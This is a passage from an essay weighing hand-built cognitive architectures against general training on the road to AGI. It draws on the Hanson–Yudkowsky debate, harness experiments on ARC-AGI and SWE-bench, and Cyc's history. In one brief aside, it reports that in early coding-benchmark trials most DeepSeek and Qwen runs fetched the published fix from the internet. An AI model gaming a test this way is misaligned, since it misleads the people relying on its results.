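They also disagreed about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought Lenat's earlier program, EURISKO, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc afterwards. Hanson found it strange to admire EURISKO but ignore Lenat's conclusion from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. On this view, people must keep adding knowledge by hand until the system can read and ask questions for itself.

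Hanson also expected AIs that could use Cyc's orderly entries to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc. Lenat and Hanson were right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of content, but wrong about how it would acquire that content.

Hanson's view of AI is based on a general view of innovation. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) gives five reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare, including that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. In 2019 he gave AI Impacts the example of locomotives. A graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 is fairly smooth, and the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total gain. He expects intelligence to be similar, with most of the value in tools that are not fully general.

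This is a good reason to start out sceptical of anyone who claims to have the one missing idea, but it is weaker evidence that no such idea exists. Every locomotive on that graph came after the steam engine, so the graph shows what small improvements contributed once a big idea was in place. Hanson allows for a few big ideas and adds that they usually need many small ones before they work.

### What AlphaGo Zero showed

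In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. One neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. A hand-written search procedure uses those estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays both sides of a game this way until one wins. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the winner and the moves the search favored. This improves the network's estimates, so the next round of search starts with better ones.

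The program was superhuman after three days. The finished program needed four of Google's specialised chips to play a match, but generating millions of practice games took far more hardware. The four-chip figure reported in MIRI (2017), the newsletter of the institute where Yudkowsky works, therefore understates how much computing power contributed to the result.

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence for his side. The new program played better without any of the tactics and standard sequences of moves that people had worked out over centuries. As he understood Hanson, such accumulated knowledge should have prevented rapid gains, and the need for specialised components from many other companies should have kept any single laboratory from getting far ahead. DeepMind had needed very few such components. Its new program was even simpler than the previous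 version, which had used separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions.

Hanson replied that he had never claimed that people had already found all the simple, general tools. Computer science has many, such as methods for sorting lists and for fitting a line to data, and they outperform humans at their tasks. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as one more. But programmers solve most problems with complex combinations of such tools, and their main difficulty is managing that complexity. So finding another tool was hardly any evidence that only a few more were needed. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, and he suggested that the human brain was one such system.

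Go is a poor basis for conclusions about general intelligence. Its rules are short and complete, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly any number of times. Both players see the whole board, and every game has a definite result. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has none of these advantages. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that humans took centuries to learn Go even though it is a closed system. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human expertise must be hard to surpass, but it doesn't answer the objection for problems where practice is slow and costly, or where people disagree about what counts as success.

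The training method was also more general than the player it produced. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point about MuZero, a later DeepMind system, describing it as a general framework for training a specialist in each game. When Patel raised this with Sutton, Sutton replied that MuZero's builders had not been trying to make one agent for all the games. So AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's view of the value of human expertise where practice is easy to get and scoring is exact. It does not settle Hanson's main claim, which was about breadth, because it played only Go.

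Language models are a better test of the two views than AlphaGo Zero, and they fit neither well. One training method has produced systems that translate, write programs and discuss law, without a separate component from a separate company for each task. This should be harder for Hanson to explain than AlphaGo Zero. But the models also depend on the accumulated human knowledge that Yudkowsky called "crap", and they came from large, well-funded organisations.

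Hanson expected broad ability to require complexity, and a language model is extremely complex, but most of that complexity comes from training rather than from people writing it. This fits Sutton's view that the contents of minds are complex and that people shouldn't write them in. If Sutton is right, Hanson can be correct about how much a general intelligence must contain and still be wrong that people have to build it part by part.

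### One ability among many

There could still be a single ability that makes a system general. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture suggested something like this to Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, in a written discussion on 11 December 2022. He imagined training a system by reward on increasingly complicated real-life tasks. Eventually it would learn enough rules of thumb to develop "General Intelligence", and could then use this to invent new rules of thumb faster, without having to store them in its weights.

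According to the transcript in *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, Christiano replied that he hated the concept of general intelligence. He preferred to talk about particular behaviours, such as thinking of new cognitive strategies, testing them by reasoning and experiment, and using the ones that look best. He did not consider that ability "magical or unique", and expected systems to have many similar abilities. Alfour agreed with him.

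In Christiano's view, training builds up rules of thumb that help a system do well at its tasks, and a habit of looking for better strategies can develop in the same way. If he is right, there is no single principle behind general intelligence for a team to find.

He made the remark as an aside and offered no evidence for it. Even if he is right, one ability among many could still matter more than the rest. Learning how to study, for example, is only one skill, but it helps a student in every subject. Language models provide some support for Christiano, since training has already taught them to notice a mistake and try another approach, abilities that Herd had expected programmers to write. It is not yet clear whether the same process can produce the deeper kind of learning that Byrnes and Sutton have in mind.

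### How far general training has come

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can do. It estimates how long each task, usually in software, takes a skilled person, and then works out how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

In its January 2026 table, METR gave GPT-4, from 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours, or about two working days. The horizon grew more than 270-fold in three years. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the newer figure is best read as a lower limit. The model fails half the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks have clearer goals and better ways to check the answer than most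 jobs do, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for two days.

This progress is the best evidence that general training can achieve a lot without a theory of the mind. Nobody wrote a separate planner for each kind of task, and the models also improved at many other things over the same period. A defender of hand-written parts can reply that METR runs the models inside a harness, and that a model would do much worse on a two-day task if it had to answer in one go. The time horizon therefore measures the model and the harness together. Better harnesses seem unlikely to account for most of a 270-fold increase, but we can't tell from the horizons alone how much they contributed.

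### What training borrowed from ideas about minds

Some general learning methods began as ideas about minds, so general learning and human insight are less separate than in Sutton's history. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case, because psychologists studied how animals learn from reward and punishment long before anyone programmed a computer to do it. In his interview with Patel, Sutton repeatedly appeals to animals. He says that they learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

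Sutton also describes the main parts of an agent: a policy for choosing actions, a value function for judging how well things are going, a way to perceive its situation, and a model of what its actions will lead to. This list is close to LeCun's modules and not far from Byrnes's account of the brain. It is consistent with Sutton's objection to writing in what a mind knows, because the four parts cover only how a mind learns and acts. But it is also the kind of list Voss has in mind when he talks about a few essential components.

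Attention, the mechanism at the centre of modern language models, has a looser connection to human cognition. As a network processes a word, it calculates how relevant the other available words are and combines information from them in proportion to their relevance. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who helped introduce attention for machine translation in 2014, has recalled thinking of how a person's eyes move back and forth between the original and the translation. Human attention is limited to a few things at a time, whereas the network can weigh thousands of words at once. The analogy suggested a useful design, which engineers then changed to suit their machines.

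The idea of step-by-step reasoning came more directly from ordinary human experience. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google noted that people usually break a hard arithmetic problem into smaller steps, and they showed language models examples of problems solved this way. Large models did much better when they wrote out their steps too. Later models learned to do this in training and no longer needed the examples.

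These examples support the modest claim that ideas about minds have helped AI and may well do so again, but not the stronger claim that such ideas give a small team an advantage. If a hint about where a translator looks counts as an idea from human cognition, then the largest AI companies already combine such ideas with conventional programming, and their opponents have no separate method to offer. To keep their claim distinct, those opponents have to argue that the right ideas would replace most of the training. Attention and step-by-step reasoning instead became far more valuable as training grew.

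A small group could find the next idea of this kind. Eight researchers at Google wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design built around attention. OpenAI used the published design to build GPT.

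## What hand-written parts add to a trained model when measured

METR's time horizons measure a model and its harness together, so they don't show how much each contributes. An experimenter has to run the same model in several harnesses to measure the harness's contribution, and can measure the model's by running several models in the same harness. Most published scores come from neither experiment, because companies often release a new model and a new harness together, and leaderboard entrants can choose both.

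When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, many people compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was misleading. The two models had played in different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. In Sol's harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

Chance also makes the effect of a harness hard to measure, because a language model's output varies from run to run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which one unchanged system's scores on a programming benchmark differed by up to 6 percentage points across ten runs. A 3-point gain reported from a single run with a new harness may therefore be due to chance.

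### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and guess that the block has to reach a gap. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two out of ten members of the public had completed. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

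To score a level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. A harness can therefore multiply a model's score just by stopping it from wasting moves.

ARC Prize's Standard harness shows the model the grid, plays the move it chooses and gives back any notes the model has written for itself. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, and deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. Sol could therefore see its recent moves, but only brief notes on why it had made them. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning from one move to the next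 and condenses the older parts of a long conversation, a step called compaction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it answers. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $17,000. The well-known 99.9% comes from a lower setting, where the Standard score was 54.8%. At low effort, the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The model apparently had little need to think hard about each move once it could keep its earlier conclusions.

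OpenAI had already tried the same two settings on Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize later measured Astra and found a difference in the same direction.

The model matters at least as much. The best score on the Standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 30.16% in July, with Claude Opus 5, and then to 62.7% in September, with Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported Opus 5's wide lead. Around the time of *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5%, ARC Prize reworded the harness's standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, but the new wording is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 60 points.

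The gap between Sol and Astra is also large when both can keep their reasoning. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which ARC Prize made easier than the official ones, while Astra scored 98.6% on the official games. Using Astra, the newer model, therefore adds about 55 points on the Standard harness and about 60 with the better memory. The better memory adds 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's.

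The Provider Adapter could loosely be called an idea from human cognition. A person playing one of these games remembers why she pressed the last key, and after an hour she remembers the rules she has worked out rather than every move. The adapter gives a model something similar, and Herd had named memory as one of two missing faculties. But nobody needed a theory of the mind to build the adapter. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs ChatGPT the same way, so the Standard harness removes something they have learned to rely on. The result shows that memory matters a great deal and that a little code can supply it to a model trained to use it.

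The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both kinds of result.

Harnesses that contain more human thinking about the games have had less consistent results. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to write harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither of those games was among the original three, so the example suggests that success sometimes does carry over.

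Some independent developers report much better results. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho has 100% on the public games. Its model can request a working simulation of the game, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Another entry, Retrodict, requires every guessed rule to fit the recorded history before the model may use a move on it. A careful person might do both. But entrants report these scores themselves, and anyone can study the public games in advance. ARC Prize has released its own harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

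Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Opus 5's 99.95% in the company's harness with the model's official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize keeps the official games private, so the company presumably used the public ones. If so, the two scores differ in the games used as well as the harness.

### Twenty-nine attempts and three judges

The older ARC-AGI-2 keeps Chollet's original format, in which a solver sees a few example grids and completes a new one, so there are no moves to remember. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes puzzles chosen so that a computer can't easily solve them by trying enormous numbers of rules. A solver may submit two answers to each puzzle.

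In February 2026 the top verified score belonged to Johan Land, an independent researcher working alone with AI assistance. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes his system, which collects up to 29 attempts at each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models receive the grids as text in some attempts and as a slightly distorted picture in others, and in a third group they have to write a program that performs the transformation. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the system stops collecting more. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 read all the attempts with their reasoning, and each votes for two answers. The code submits the two answers with the most votes.

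This helped on one puzzle where twelve attempts produced the same wrong grid, eight produced a second wrong grid, and only one was right, so a majority vote would have discarded the correct answer. The judges identified a rule shared by most attempts, which involved stamping a pattern onto the grid. The attempts differed over what to do when the pattern ran past the edge, so the judges used the two permitted answers to cover both possibilities.

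Land's system scored 72.9%. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest effort, scored 52.9%, and Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6%. Land also lists 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro alone, but his own leaderboard table credits that score to a refinement system from a company called Poetiq. Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 and cost about 20 times as much per puzzle. Failed calls to the models may have inflated the cost, since a run on public puzzles cost half as much.

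Very little of that gain needed an elaborate judge. In the public run, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. Land calculates that a majority vote would have missed seven of these, and that the judges solved another by combining parts of several failed attempts. The other 120 needed only many attempts and a count of the most common answer. The judges also rejected a correct answer on 17 grids, often because they favoured the most common answer. One would expect this weakness when a checker shares the tendencies of the model it checks. Land made only one full run, which cost about $2,400, so these counts are rough.

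Land's failed experiments bear more directly on hand-coded thinking. He tried making the models identify the objects, then the transformation, before solving the puzzle. He also tried prompts with named reasoning steps and hints to look for symmetry or rotation. The more closely he prescribed the thinking, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles, and he settled on a prompt that does little more than present the examples. These were not controlled experiments, but they still count against the hope that writing down how people solve such puzzles will help a strong model solve them.

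### Search with an exact test

Hand-written code contributes more clearly when it can score answers without relying on a model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a working program and a second program that scores it, both written by people. The system then picks promising earlier versions from a database, has Gemini models propose changes, runs each changed version, and stores it with its score. After many rounds, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49.

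Google DeepMind's researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. The results on matrix multiplication and a geometry problem got worse when the models had only the original program to improve, without the growing database. They also got worse when the researchers used only a small model. So the loop and the model each contributed something the other couldn't replace.

This is good evidence that conventional programming can add a lot to a trained model. It is weaker evidence for ideas from human cognition, since the loop resembles natural selection more than human thought. The loop works only where somebody can write the scoring program.

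### Simple and elaborate coding agents

Programming has by far the most experiments that keep the model fixed. Many use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, in which the agent must change the code so that tests pass.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and about 800 tokens (word fragments) of instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial product, adds tools for files and searches, summarises long conversations, and sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step. OpenCode, an open-source product, falls between the two. They ran the models offline because, in early trials with internet access, most DeepSeek and Qwen runs had fetched the published fix.

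No harness was consistently best. On a set of 445 problems, averaged over four models, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, and the margin of error rules out an average difference of more than about 1.2 points. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of them. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. In Claude Code, the weakest model solved 11 of the 45 in its first run and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36.

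The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a similar pattern on questions for a research assistant. A harness that greatly helped one model made Anthropic's small Haiku model less likely to succeed.

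Even mini-SWE-agent is a harness, with a loop and a way to run commands, and a model could hardly repair a large program without these. The experiments show that this first small piece of code is essential and that most of what engineers have added since makes little difference to the score. The problems are also public, so some models may have seen the solutions in training, which would make harnesses look more alike than they are.

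*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a test on longer work than fixing one bug, which may be too short a task to need an elaborate harness. In the test, an agent receives a chain of requests and has to build on its own earlier changes to the same software. On 58 such chains, none of three fuller harnesses raised the success rate of any of four models above what that model achieved with mini-SWE-agent. When a model failed in both kinds of harness, it first went wrong at the same request about half the time.

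Other studies have found bigger differences. Liu and Han cite one in which five harnesses with the same model differed by 27.4 points. But a single harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the spread partly reflects how well the researchers connected each harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that success rates differed by at most 8 points but token use differed 40-fold. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness on a fixed model. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens with no matching gain in quality.

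### Memory and planning one at a time

Comparing whole products can hide the benefit of a useful part if another part is harmful. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues therefore built one harness and changed its memory, planning and tools separately. They used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and a Mistral model for comparison.

Memory here means deciding what to keep when the record of the work no longer fits in the model's input. The harness can replace old results with short placeholders, have the model summarise them, or do both. These measures raised the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 points when there was room for 32,000 tokens, but by only 2.7 points when there was room for 128,000. Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from ending early for lack of space. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different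 Harness*, used a window of 20,480 tokens and raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169 by shortening old results and intervening when the model got stuck.

Fan and colleagues also tested something closer to human recall. The harness stored the original of each result it shortened, and the model could ask for that original later. In 32 comparisons, this option improved the score 15 times, lowered it 14 times and made no difference three times. In more than half of the settings where models had the option, they never used it. Herd expected a great deal from a memory that the agent can search. This experiment doesn't refute him, because it covers only recall within a single task, and he also had in mind lessons from earlier tasks. But it does show that providing a memory is not enough if the model hasn't learned when to use it.

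The harness had the model write a plan at the start and update it along the way, and showed it the plan at every turn. With planning, the smallest Nemotron model, which has 30 billion adjustable numbers, improved from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without a plan, it had ended two-thirds of its runs before changing any code. The largest Nemotron model, with 550 billion, fell from 67.8% to 65.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Planning still made its runs about 30% cheaper, mainly because it repeated fewer checks after making its changes. That model also did slightly better with only a command line than with a full set of tools.

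The table collects the main comparisons, including some where the model changed and the harness stayed the same. Gains are in percentage points.

| Task | Fixed part | Varied part | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, official games | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard harness to Provider Adapter | +35.9 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept and old text condensed | +25.0 | OpenAI |
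| ARC-AGI-3, official games | Standard harness | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | +54.9 | ARC Prize, OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-2, official puzzles | GPT-5.2 as main model | Used alone, to 29 attempts from three models with judges | +20.0 | Land |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | The same attempts | Majority vote to judges | +4.8 | Land |
| ARC-AGI-2 | No added harness | GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5 | +37.5 | Land, The Decoder |
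| SWE-bench Verified, 32,000-token window | Average of four models | Memory management added | +35.7 | Fan and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, 128,000-token window | Average of four models | Memory management added | +2.7 | Fan and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | Smallest Nemotron-3 model | Planning added | +11.6 | Fan and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | Largest Nemotron-3 model | Planning added | −2.0 | Fan and colleagues |
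| SWE-bench Verified, 445 problems | Average of four models | mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code | +0.2 | Liu and Han |
| SWE-bench Verified, 45 hardest problems | Claude Code | Weakest model to Claude Opus 5.5 | +55.6 | Liu and Han |

### When the next model arrives

Land's lead did not last long. Nine days after ARC Prize announced his result, Google reported 84.6% for a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, and by July Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%. Land had written that his method should also improve with stronger models, but that its advantage over the best single model would probably shrink.

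Some of the models' progress on ARC-AGI-2 may come from practice on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize believes the leading models have trained on large amounts of similar material, by accident or on purpose. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of general reasoning than they appear to be. The reason for the progress matters little to someone selling a harness, though, if the next model no longer needs it.

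A general model also overtook a specialised mathematics system from Google within four months. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician, in which several AI agents work together on a problem, scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. In September, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, or 98% according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These scores come from different models and partly different problems, so they can't show how much Google's agents added. Measuring that would require a score for the co-mathematician's Gemini model working alone.

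The results on planning fit this pattern, if larger models can stand in for later ones. Another sign comes from Liu and Han, who ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. On the 45 hardest problems, the number it solved was within one of the number it solved with the current release. A year of work on the harness had made no measurable difference on those problems.

ARC-AGI-3 is the main exception. The better memory helped Astra at least as much as it had helped Sol, so a stronger model did not make it unnecessary. The gap between the harnesses shrank from about 80 points at low reasoning effort to 36 at the maximum, which suggests that a model can partly make up for poor memory by reasoning more and taking better notes. A later model might close the rest of the gap, but it would use extra compute to replace code that needs very little.

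Whether a gain lasts seems to depend on the kind of code that produces it. Instructions on how to plan or reason lose their value as training teaches models to do these things. A model can't keep information between calls, run commands or measure a result exactly just by producing text, and code that does these things has stayed useful with the strongest models. Most of this code is generic software that a model company can easily provide itself. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas to move from independent researchers into the companies' own harnesses and then into their models. A small team that finds a valuable idea may therefore lose its advantage within months.

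Nearly all of these experiments use puzzles or programming tasks that a computer can score, and most of the tasks would take a person minutes or hours. Memory could matter much more in a job that lasts for months. None of the studies compares a full cognitive architecture such as Soar with a minimal harness on the same model, so they test engineers' versions of memory and planning rather than the best designs psychology could offer.

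Models have also begun to write some of the parts themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code in a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

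## How long earlier attempts took and what forecasts say now

A programmer can give a language model a memory or a loop for checking its work in a few weeks. Building general intelligence is a much bigger job, and since the 1950s researchers have been predicting when it will be achieved. Those predictions, and the time their projects actually took, are the most direct evidence on whether it could happen quickly.

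### Predictions since 1955

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They wrote that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", which included using language and forming concepts. This was optimistic, but it was not a forecast of AGI in one summer, though people often describe it as one. More importantly here, the proposal assumed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Anyone who wants to program a mind directly still has to assume something similar.

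In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years". Machines couldn't do that by 1985, and nothing built on his approach has done it since.

The best-known prediction from this period is the least reliable, because Minsky later said he had been misquoted. In November 1970, Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. It is fairer to judge him by his book *Computation* (1967), where he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will substantially be solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction was also wrong, though by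 less.

Later predictions from people building such systems tend to come with conditions. Goertzel called a 2006 talk *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*. In 2024 he said human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years, the same interval *Life* had attributed to Minsky. Voss gave no date in *Essentials of general intelligence* in 2002, but he expected the solution to look rather obvious in retrospect and said the trick was to choose a few critical development options correctly. More than two decades later, he gives a schedule of 18 to 24 months, starting only once he can hire enough people.

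A forecast that depends on funding is hard to refute, because if the money never comes, the forecaster can offer the same interval again ten years later. Voss and Goertzel may be right that they have had too little funding. But an investor can learn more from whether their projects have met the smaller targets they could afford than from a schedule that has never begun.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The sample probably exaggerates optimism, since people who think human-level AI is a century away have less reason to publish a date. Still, it suggests that a forecaster's confidence and credentials are poor reasons to trust a particular date.

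### Cyc's ten-year plan

Cyc is the best case to study because its founders wrote down a schedule and said in advance what would count as failure. Lenat started it in 1984 at MCC, a Texas research consortium of American computer companies. EURISKO and an earlier program of his had produced discoveries for a while and then stopped producing new ones, so he wanted people to enter a broad base of common sense first.

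In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd planned to do this in about a decade. They would first encode one article of each of about 400 kinds, then all of the roughly 30,000 articles in a one-volume desk encyclopedia. Most articles were a single paragraph, and the researchers assumed that one person could encode one paragraph a day, which comes to 150 person-years at 200 working days a year.

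Lenat and his colleagues knew that the facts in an article were easier to handle than the meanings of its words. An article on grebes, a kind of water bird, might mention their small wings. The researchers found six possible meanings of "small" here, including small compared with a metre stick, small for a water bird and small for the grebe's own body. Someone had to choose the right meaning and, if necessary, create a new kind of entry for it.

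The larger difficulty was everything the writer had left out. One pair of test sentences was about Napoleon dying on St Helena and Wellington being saddened. Connecting them requires knowing that Wellington was still alive and heard the news. Explaining why he would have heard it requires knowing that news of famous people travels and that people enjoy being the one to pass it on. The team ended up giving the program a rough tree of human goals, with survival and emotional well-being near the top.

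The plan depended on articles becoming easier to encode. In 1985 a typical new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that the number would fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand. They also expected the system to help add new entries as it grew, by finding similar ones to copy and by drawing analogies. They wrote that they should rethink the entire project if they could not encode the first 400 kinds of article within a few years.

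Five years later, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might finish in another five years. By then the team had turned its attention from the facts in encyclopedias to the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume readers already have. It had also found that its original format, which listed the properties of each concept, was too weak to express what one country believes another wants, so it moved to a much more expressive logical language.

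### A million rules, then thirty million

By 1995 the Cyc project had taken a hundred person-years of work, and people had written about a million common-sense rules, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat (1995) explained in *CYC* that a million had been the target from the start. That was supposed to be enough for the system to begin collecting more knowledge through reading and machine learning in the mid-1990s. He wrote that the project was moving towards that point and that he had very high hopes for both kinds of learning over the next ten years.

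The team wrote about as many rules as it had planned, roughly on schedule, but the system did not begin to educate itself as expected. This is more damaging than a delay. A late project may just need more time, but this team had already supplied what was missing according to its theory.

They kept adding rules. In 2001 Lenat hoped that the public would help and that Cyc would know as much as an ordinary person by 2007. In 2016 a new company was selling the technology, partly because of Cyc's "doneness", Lenat said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Its uses included finding patients for clinical studies and looking for insider dealing. Cyc had found one possible case of insider dealing because an organisation chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know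 each other.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), written near the end of Lenat's life, reports that about 50 people had worked on Cyc for four decades, which it puts at 2,000 person-years, and had written tens of millions of rules and facts by hand. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, gives totals of 30 million rules and $200 million. That is about $100,000 per person-year, and only about $5 million per year.

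The finished Cyc can work out that someone watching their daughter take her first step is probably smiling. It combines the facts that a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, and people smile when someone they love accomplishes something. It can show each step and the source of each rule. Lenat and Marcus say that it often builds arguments a hundred steps long in seconds.

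Cyc reasoned quickly by relying on many specialised programs, which is awkward for anyone hoping for a few general principles. It had 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, including one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. It also had a general reasoning program that could in principle handle anything, but the team switched it off around 2013 after noticing that more than a million queries in a row had called on it as a last resort and run out of time. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. When Cyc was too slow for a new customer, the team asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another specialised program from the answer. Each new field therefore tended to need more work from people, whereas a general learner should need less.

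Lenat and Marcus are describing Lenat's own system, and few outsiders could check it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and says that the company's secrecy made matters worse. The secrecy also makes Liu's finding less certain, but a company with a machine that could educate itself would have had strong reason to demonstrate it.

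Cyc took more than 13 times the 150 person-years originally estimated, though the comparison is rough because the estimate covered only encyclopedia entry and the work later changed. It also took 16 to 22 times the effort that Voss says he needs, but he rejects entering knowledge by hand, so Cyc's failure doesn't test his design. The project's experience with team size does apply to him, because his schedule depends on making his team about five times as large. Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc, experimented with larger teams and generally got less done in total, because the work lost coherence and there were more layers of management.

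### Soar, OpenCog and the rest of the field

Soar dates from 1983, so its builders have been working on it slightly longer than Cyc's. Unlike Lenat, they did not promise general intelligence by a certain year. Soar has done well as a research programme, and its results include the simulated pilot and the game-learning Rosie. But Laird still finds essential elements missing, and nothing in Soar's history suggests they will be added quickly.

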